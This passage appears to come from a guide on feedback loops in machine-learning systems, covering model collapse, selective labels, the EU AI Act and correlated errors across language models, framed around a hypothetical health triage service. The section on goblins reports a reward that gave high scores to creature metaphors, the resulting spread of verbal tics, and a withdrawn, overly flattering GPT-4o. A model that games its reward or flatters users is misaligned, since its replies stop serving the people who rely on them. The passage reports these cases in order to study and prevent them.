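Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data it brings about. Their example, with numbers added here, is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. It lands heads 60% of the time, plus 0.3 percentage points for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 64.3% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 64.3% of the time. A forecast of 75% is further from the actual rate of heads, which is then 67.5%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230) because it makes heads more likely and the outcome easier to predict. *Identifying Predictions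 That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that a stable model can never have a lower loss than the optimal one. Neither kind is necessarily good for people, since a system can reduce its loss by pushing them towards predictable outcomes.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how this could happen in a hospital. The hospital has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it now treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people it would help most. These invented survival rates show the effect, assuming equal numbers of patients with each type:

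| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Alive after six months, model decides | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The model looks better after launch because 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

Acting on a model's predictions can also make it look less accurate. If doctors give an effective drug to people the model identifies as at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and the model will seem to have overestimated their risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore argue against judging a medical model in use by its accuracy alone. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody, but the advice seems sound more generally. The team should compare patients' health with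 and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial.

The health line would have this problem if its developers labelled messages by whether the patient later went to an emergency department. Good advice from a nurse might prevent the visit, and the next model would then learn to classify such messages as routine. The developers can avoid this by basing the labels on the nurse's judgement when reading the message.

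### Fixed tests and repeated retraining

Recommender systems choose videos, songs or products for each user and learn from the user's reactions. These systems are prone to selective labels because an item that nobody sees can't get clicks. Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the resulting bias.

Most tests of bias remedies leave out the feedback loop. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies used past data and never updated the model. Such a test can show that a remedy reduces bias once, but not what happens when the corrected system starts producing its own data. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers for studies that tested a remedy through repeated updates, either in simulation or with live users, and found only 24, of which 22 were about recommenders.

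One of the 24 studies, from 2022, examined systems that suggest new contacts on a social network. It simulated many rounds of retraining and found that remedies that worked at first could fail in the long run. This is good reason to distrust a single test, but the literature doesn't yet show how often a single test misleads. The studies used different simulators and measures, and 13 of the 24 reported only performance, such as clicks, not fairness.

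Simulated users also behave as the researchers assume they will. Ten of the studies used live A/B tests, which give different versions of a system to different users. These tests are more realistic, but they expose real people to the faults, and the versions can influence each other if they learn from the same pool of data.

The health line's team could simulate six months of retraining before launch. The nurses would read 60,000 pilot messages, which takes about 12 hours, and the team would divide them into six batches, one for each month. After each batch, the team would hide the nurses' verdicts on messages the model did not flag, log those messages as the live software would, and retrain. It would then check each version of the model against all the nurses' verdicts. If the catch rate for the second group fell from 60% to 36% and then 22%, the team would know that its logging rule was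 dangerous. It could repeat the simulation with random checks to see whether they stop the fall. The team could not tell from the simulation whether patients had stopped writing, so it would still need to watch each group's share of messages after launch.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Two of the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems deal with feedback loops. Article 10 requires developers to look for, prevent and correct biases in their data that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It emphasizes cases where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

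Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit biased feedback loops and address any that occur with "appropriate mitigation measures", according to the European Commission's page. A lawyer might argue that the health line's model does not keep learning, because the service retrains it separately and releases a new version each month. Article 10 would still matter, since the monthly logs are training data. Neither article prescribes a method, such as random checks, or sets an acceptable level of distortion. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal difficulties with the provisions on robustness.

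Neither article applies yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains both (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The health line would probably fall under the December 2027 deadline, which covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. Some medical devices would have until August 2028.

The amendment also makes some bias checks easier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only the developers of these systems had this permission. A health service could therefore compare its random samples by ethnic group as well as by language, subject to safeguards.

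Developers who follow the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. But by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Until the rest appear, the health line's managers would have to decide for themselves what counts as appropriate mitigation. They would have a stronger case with an inspector if they could show each month's random sample, each message's chance of being selected and the resulting estimate of missed emergencies.

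## Checking model output and user ratings that return to training

Like a service's decisions, the text a model writes and the ratings users give it can return as training data. The fifth check is to trace both the text and the ratings before the next model trains on them.

Suppose the health line starts training on model output and user ratings. Its training data contain only about 400 urgent messages in the second language, so the team asks a language model to write 3,600 more. A model also drafts replies for the nurses to send, and patients rate each reply. These two loops add material to the training data, whereas selective labels left outcomes out of the logs.

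### Model collapse in its simplest case

Model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety when models train repeatedly on model-made data, can happen without a neural network. For example, suppose we draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², which measures its spread. We then fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. We discard the numbers, draw 100 more from the fitted curve, and repeat.

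The fitted mean is the average of the draws, x̄. The fitted variance is their average squared distance from x̄:

s² = (1/n) Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)²

This is slightly too small on average, because x̄ is always at least as close to the draws as the true mean is. The average squared distance from μ equals s² + (x̄ − μ)². Its expected value is σ², and the expected value of (x̄ − μ)² is σ²/n, so

E[s²] = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ²

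With 100 draws, the expected variance falls by 1% a round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of the original. Extreme values become rare fastest. At 37% of the original variance, and with the mean unchanged, the share of values more than two of the original standard deviations from the mean falls from about 1 in 22 to about 1 in 1,000.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the 1% shortfall but does not prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the variance, so the variance shrinks in a typical chain of models, while in a few chains it grows enough to keep the average steady. With 100 draws a round, a typical chain has about 36%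 of its variance left after 100 rounds, although the average over all chains is still 100%. A team that simulated many chains and looked only at the average would miss the collapse.

Rare categories can vanish much faster. If 1 in 1,000 messages describes a certain drug reaction and the team generates 1,000 messages, there is a 37% chance that none will mention it. A model trained only on those messages would have no examples of the reaction to learn from, and neither would any model trained only on its output.

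Bigger samples slow this down. With 10,000 draws a round, the expected variance would fall by only about 1% in 100 rounds. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) proved that to keep the error bounded across many kinds of model, the sample size has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. For estimating a mean, for example, doubling the sample every round is enough.

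### The 2024 experiment on language models

Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention by showing it in a language model. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue every passage in the training set, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text, but the damage was minor when they mixed in a random 10% of it each round. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

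OPT-125m was tiny even by 2024 standards, and the experiment fine-tuned an existing model rather than training one from scratch. Shumailov and colleagues' distinction between early and late collapse has held up better than their numerical results. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data. Early collapse is more dangerous for the health line because average accuracy can stay high while the model loses information about unusual emergencies.

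### Replacing data or adding to it

In these experiments, each generation's data mostly replaced the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if developers keep all the data instead. They calculated the exact error for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. This table shows that error as a multiple of the first model's error.

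| Models in the chain | Replace the data each round | Replace it with a synthetic set that grows each round | Keep all real and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

When data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set, so it adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the middle column, where all of the data are synthetic, the error still grows without limit, so more data alone doesn't explain the benefit.

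Experiments with small language models gave the same pattern. The error on new stories rose when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when the researchers kept both. The "real" stories had also been generated, by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a model that generated faces, the error still rose slowly when the researchers kept all the data, and the faces lost details such as glasses. Accumulating data can therefore keep the average error from growing without limit, but some rare features can still be lost.

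### Can a small share of synthetic data do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. For linear regression with plenty of data, their result is roughly

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, σ² the noise in the answers, p the share of synthetic data, and c² the mismatch between synthetic and real data. Adding examples reduces the first term but not the second.

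Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs. A 1% synthetic share adds 0.0001 to the error. With 10,000 examples, the ordinary error is 0.01, so the synthetic data increase the total by only 1%. With a million examples, the ordinary error is 0.0001, so the synthetic data double it. A 10% share adds 0.01, which doubles the error with 10,000 examples.

The two papers are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. The evidence for a plateau in error is weaker in practice than in theory. When Dohmatob and colleagues mixed good synthetic stories into the training data of a small language model, its progress slowed, but they did not observe the plateau they expected.

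The formula does show why the team should calculate the synthetic share separately for each group. The health line's 3,600 invented messages would be 8% of all its training messages, but 90% of its urgent messages in the second language. If the formula applied to that group alone, the added error would be about 120 times the amount calculated from the overall share.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attributed much of the dispute to differing definitions. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of variety or of rare cases. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser's team said it was evidence that collapse had been avoided. At the end of 2025, *Epistemic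 diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) noted that the field still had no general definition.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that the largest models will lose some rare cases but will not suffer a catastrophic loss of quality, because developers keep old data and filter new data. This seems right, though Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on accumulation and so is not neutral. The forecast is also about models trained on the whole web, which nobody deletes between training runs. A health service, by contrast, might well delete last year's messages to protect patients' privacy. If it then retrained on recent model-generated text, it would be replacing its data, which is the harmful case.

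### What the 2026 results add

Work published in 2026 adds detail on when training on mixed data is safe, but each result depends on assumptions that a real service may not meet.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, proved that a chain of models approaches the truth if fresh real data arrive every round and developers keep all earlier data. The share of real data limits how fast the error is guaranteed to shrink. A model whose error halves with four times as much real data keeps that rate if more than half of each round's new data are real. If only 10% are real, halving the guaranteed error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

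The real data must also be unbiased. Wang and colleagues show that if the real data have a fixed bias, the models converge on the biased picture. The health line's models would therefore learn from its uncorrected logs, more and more reliably, that the second language group has fewer emergencies. Correcting the real data over time removes the problem.

Models also train on each other's output. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represented these relationships as a network and found that whether a model collapses depends on its sources and on their sources in turn. They define collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. Suppose the health line's model trains partly on nurses' records and partly on messages from a supplier whose model learns only from its own output. In their theory, both models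 collapse, even though the nurses' records are sound. The proofs assume that all the models are learning the same thing, and cover linear regression and other standard statistical methods. Even so, the result is a good reason to ask suppliers where their synthetic data came from.

Stricter checks on generated examples don't always improve the model trained on them, as Sheen and Zhou (2026) showed in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*. Stricter checks leave fewer examples, and those that pass may be mostly ones the model already handled well. When training updated only part of the model, a common way to save money, the error first fell and then rose as the checks tightened. Their analysis uses linear regression and assumes a verifier that measures every error perfectly. A nurse checking invented messages might have the same effect by accepting textbook descriptions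 of heart attacks and rejecting strange but realistic ones.

If nobody recorded where a text came from, the team can try to detect model-made material. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores a whole collection by the variety of its vocabulary, its share of rare word sequences and how far three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The tool needs a sample of text from before generative AI was common. With a simple cut-off, it wrongly flagged clean collections four times as often as planned, and the researchers had to recalibrate it for each subject. They tested it only on English, and at their small scale they found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text, so they could not show that removing such text helps. The health line would need old messages in both languages to use such a tool, and would do better to record the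 origin of each text from the start.

### Does recursive training amplify bias?

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether gender bias grows when a language model learns from its own text. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, either by continuing the openings of real ones or by imitating three examples. The researchers trained it on only the new biographies and repeated this for five rounds.

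After each round, the model had to choose a person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician. The gap score is higher when the model is right more often for one sex than for the other. MMLU is a general-knowledge test on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Training text | Gender gap score | Correct professions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 13.18 | 80.1% | 42.1% |
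| Real openings, round 1 | 15.84 | 80.8% | 42.0% |
| Real openings, round 5 | 19.38 | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| Imitations, round 2 | 18.82 | 78.9% | 38.8% |
| Imitations, round 5 | 13.45 | 71.7% | 24.6% |

The first round with real openings is the most worrying result, because the gap widened while both accuracy measures barely moved. Proskurina and colleagues conclude more generally that bias grows before ordinary measures reveal a problem. The later rounds are weaker evidence for this, because general knowledge also fell sharply. They point to steadily improving perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that generated text is easier to predict. With imitations, the gap had fallen almost to its starting level by round five, possibly because the model had become worse for everyone.

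Other experiments suggest that amplification is not automatic. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed a small Google model through three rounds and describes its gender bias as moving towards an equilibrium, though three rounds are too few to confirm this.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. They counted a trait as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. When the models learned from generated documents, this happened in only 12 of 270 trials. Small changes could reverse the outcome. In one chat experiment, the trait was amplified with 24 starting examples but faded with 26. In both the document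 and chat settings, models whose traits grew also tended to become incoherent, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

Preference training, in which a model sees two replies and learns to favour the one marked as better, was different. Roe and colleagues always marked the newer model's reply as better than the original model's, to imitate users who like what a model has become. Traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous round's model, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model.

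Restarting is therefore a sensible precaution for the health line's monthly retraining, but it may not stop social bias from growing. Proskurina and colleagues report that gender bias grew even when they restarted training each round. Roe and colleagues also cite earlier work in which political bias grew across rounds in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. These experiments all used fairly small models, and none shows how much bias a leading developer's data pipeline would add.

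### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

A commercial example of such a loop became public in April 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures frequently in metaphors.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", which was meant to use playful language. OpenAI trained this personality with a reward that scored how well replies fitted the style. The reward unintentionally gave especially high scores to metaphors involving creatures.

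In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, and the investigators compared settings. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the rate of mentions was about 78 times as high in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The investigators then compared training outputs for the same task that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward scored outputs with the creature words higher.

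This did not explain why the model also mentioned goblins outside Nerdy. The investigators found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instruction as with it, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. Some model-written replies then became examples for further training. The investigators found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

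OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered Nerdy. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

The evidence that the reward was at fault is strong, because the investigators compared outputs for the same tasks. It is less clear how much of the later spread came from reused replies, since OpenAI does not report training a version without them. The episode also differs from the bell-curve example of collapse, in which rare things disappear, because a rare word became common.

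Goblins are easy to notice and do little harm. On the health line, the equivalent might be a habit of reassuring patients. Patients would probably rate "this is nothing to worry about" more highly than "go to hospital tonight", and a habit learned from replies about colds could spread to replies about chest pain. A similar process may have produced the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

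### What to do before each retraining

The team should record whether a person or a model wrote each training example, which model version and instructions produced it, and who edited it. A model's draft edited by a nurse counts as both. This record lets the team remove a faulty batch without having to search for suspicious words. Such a search can find distinctive words like "goblin", but not misplaced reassurance.

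Next, the team should send the same 10,000 test messages to the old and new versions and compare the replies. If a word appeared in 10 of the old replies, a 175% rise would take it to about 27, which is unlikely to be chance if the word was chosen in advance. Among thousands of words, though, some will rise that much by chance, so the team should check any words that stand out on fresh messages. It should also count behaviour, such as how often replies advise urgent care, and break the results down by language and type of complaint. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, suggest watching for fewer distinct word sequences and worse performance on rare cases.

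The team should test the reward separately. They could write a more reassuring version of existing replies, changing nothing else, and keep 500 pairs that nurses consider equally good. If reassurance had no effect on the reward, the more reassuring reply would score higher in about 250 pairs, and chance alone would rarely take that count outside the range from 228 to 272. A count of 300 would show that reassurance raises the reward even when it doesn't improve the reply. The team should also test pairs in which reassurance is dangerous, where the blunter reply should score higher nearly every time.

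Human data should stay in every training run. The health line can keep its original 40,000 messages, where privacy rules allow, and add the random samples that nurses already read. It should also set aside some human-written messages for testing only, since a test made of generated text would lack the same kinds of messages that the generator fails to produce.

People should check generated examples before the model is trained on them, and record which they reject as well as which they accept. Reading the 3,600 generated messages would take the nurses almost as long as finding another 400 real urgent ones in the second language. The real messages would include complaints that a language model might never generate, so the team should collect those first and use generated messages only for emergencies too rare to find among real ones.

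## Measuring whether different models make the same errors

The sixth check is whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes or repeat them. Suppose the health line's managers are thinking of renting a second model and sending the nurses every message that either model flags. The second model would help only with emergencies that the first one misses, so its overall accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to rent it.

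A backup that takes over only when the main model is down has to be accurate and run on separate cloud and network services. It can make the same errors as the main model without leaving patients worse off than usual.

### How often two models are wrong together

Suppose two models each have an error rate of p. The error correlation, ρ (rho), is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. Its definition is

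ρ = [P(both wrong) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Here p² is how often both would be wrong by chance, and p(1 − p) is the variance of each model's errors, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models are each wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.4, both are wrong in 2.15% of cases, nearly nine times as many. At that correlation, the second model is wrong 43% of the time when the first is wrong, instead of 5%.

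The health line's model misses 20,000 of the second language group's 50,000 urgent messages a day. If a second model had the same miss rate and independent errors, both models would miss 8,000 of them. If their errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.4, both would miss 12,800.

Each model added to a vote helps less than the one before. If ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, N models count for about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a standard result that *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies to language models. When ρ is 0.4, ten models are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 2.5.

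### Evidence from more than 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. It used three datasets: 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 résumé-job pairs.

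On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

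Unlike ρ, this measure covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. It is also useless when the only choices are "urgent" and "routine", because two wrong answers are then always the same. It matters most for votes with many possible answers. If four of nine models are right, the right answer wins when the other five all give different wrong answers, but loses when those five agree.

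### When one model judges another

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers because human markers are slow and expensive, but shared errors distort the marks. If a judge model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own, it will mark those same 10 wrong answers as correct when another model gives them.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
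|---|---|---|
| Questions it gets wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Of those, the judge also gets wrong | 8 | 3 |
| Of those, both give the same wrong answer | 5 | 2 |
| True score | 80 | 96 |
| Score from the judge | 83 | 91 |

The weaker model gains marks for repeating the judge's mistakes, and the stronger one loses marks for being right when the judge is wrong. As a result, the judge's scores show a gap of 8 points when the real gap is 16. Kim and colleagues also found this pattern on the leaderboards, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. They therefore advise checking each pairing of judge and model against correct answers.

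A panel of models acting as judges may not correct errors that the models share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

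Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Buying from different companies was no protection either, since each of the three most correlated pairs came from two different developers. Models do not need to communicate to agree like this: *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models asked separately for trading signals still agreed. (AI agents that check one another's work can also pass errors on.)

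Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be equivalent to roughly twice as many independent judges as the panel of models. However, some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may have been a reasonable minority view. The model panel also included models that were already old, such as GPT-4o, and newer models could be either more similar to each other or less similar.

### Shared faults or hard questions?

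Correlated errors do not prove that two models share a fault. Suppose the health line's two models each miss 10% of the first group's urgent messages and 40% of the second's, and that their errors are independent within each group. The same message is then missed by both models 1% of the time in the first group and 16% in the second, or 8.5% overall. Each model misses 25% overall, so if their errors were independent across all messages, regardless of language, both would miss only 6.25%. The error correlation is 0.12, although the models share only a higher error rate in the second language.

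Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with this in mind. One of them had worked on the earlier study with Kim. They used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which predicts each result from the model and the question:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(a<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>j</sub> + d<sub>i</sub>)

Here θ<sub>j</sub> is the model's ability, d<sub>i</sub> is how easy the question is, and a<sub>i</sub> is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. The researchers subtracted these predictions from the actual results and checked whether pairs of models still succeeded and failed together. The correlations were strong when they treated all questions as equally difficult, but much of the correlation disappeared when they let difficulty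 vary, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The method can miss shared blind spots because it infers each question's difficulty from the same models' results. If every model has the same blind spot, they all fail the same questions, and the method classes those questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation emerged as the researchers added other companies' models. The same thing happened with 40 closely related models that predicted people's incomes.

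Anyone who claims to have found monoculture, or its absence, therefore has to state two choices. The first is the baseline, the level of agreement they would consider unremarkable. An analyst might count only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy explains, or beyond what accuracy and question difficulty explain together. The second is which models and questions to include. Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation, so the data alone can't show whether there is monoculture. They recommend trying several defensible baselines and investigating if the answers differ, as their own did. On Hugging Face, models grouped by who had built them rather than by what they were good at, which the researchers take as evidence of some monoculture. They could not tell whether there was monoculture on Helm.

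Another option is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli sorted the sentence pairs by how much the 100 people disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors among equally contested pairs. This kept the effect of difficulty and removed any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so what people find hard explains little of the correlation. But models may find a sentence hard for reasons that people would not notice.

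The dispute matters less for someone deciding whether to buy a second model. In the example above, both models miss 8.5% of emergencies whatever the reason. The reason does affect the remedy. A different model may help if the first two learned from the same flawed data, but probably won't if the messages are too vague for any model to classify.

### When competing firms share an algorithm

Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike. The obvious danger is that they all fail at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can also lower the quality of decisions even when no such failure occurs.

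In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose one of three candidates is outstanding. The algorithm ranks that person first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%. Each recruiter ranks that person first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. This table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

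| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 45% | 53% |
| Firm uses its recruiter | 43% | 47% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each has a 45% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 47% if each used its own recruiter. This is because both firms miss the candidate if the shared algorithm ranks that person last, whereas a second recruiter might still choose someone the first one missed.

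Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. A shared algorithm can still be harmless if it is accurate enough. In the example, it must rank the outstanding candidate first more than about 87% of the time.

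Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) left open how large the loss could be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) found that firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. In the example, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to use its recruiter. That way, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 95.5% of the time, compared with 90% when both use the algorithm, so the loss is only about 6%.

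A guarantee of half is weak, although they call the result reassuring. It also requires each source of advice to be more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. An algorithm biased against a group may fail that condition, and the guarantee weakens as the failures get worse.

### Who gains and who loses in hiring

Applicants may gain from monoculture on average. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) studied markets with many firms, a fixed number of jobs and applicants who can choose between offers. In these markets, sharing an algorithm changes which applicants find work but not how many.

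If firms judge applicants separately, a strong applicant whom one firm underrates can still be hired by another. With enough firms, nearly all the jobs go to the strongest applicants, provided that very large scoring errors are rare. If the firms share an algorithm, one score that happens to be too low can get a strong applicant rejected by every firm. But anyone with a high score gets offers from every firm and can take the one they prefer, so those who are hired get jobs they like more.

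Kim and colleagues tested these ideas by simulating a job market with their 20 models' ratings of real résumés. In the first test, every firm interviewed the top quarter of its own ranking. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used a range of language models, about 20% got none. If they had all used one model for the same job, 75% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

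The second test had 60 applicants and 30 jobs, so half the applicants missed out however the firms ranked them. As Peng and Garg predicted, applicants got the jobs they liked most when all the firms shared one model. Sharing a model also gave firms the worst hires of any market that used language models. Firms did best with recent models from different companies, even though those models agreed more than models picked at random, so accuracy mattered more than variety. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms ranked people at random, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one. When the firms shared a model, they were only about twice as likely.

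The benefit to applicants depends on the number of jobs being fixed, so that one person's rejection leaves a place for another. This is not true of loans or the health line. If several health services miss the same kind of emergency, nobody else is better off.

### Forecasts from several models

Forecasting clearly shows the harm done by shared errors, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions that had already been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models together are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, though the formula for votes gives 1.2.

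The correlation probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data, although leaving out the most suspicious questions barely changed the result.

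Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch. The estimated effect was not statistically significant, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every way of combining five forecasts from five newer models on 113 questions, with at most three forecasts from any one model. This limit meant that every combination had to include at least two models. The best one used four. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination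 on the same questions they used to score it, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new ones.

### Training models to fail on different cases

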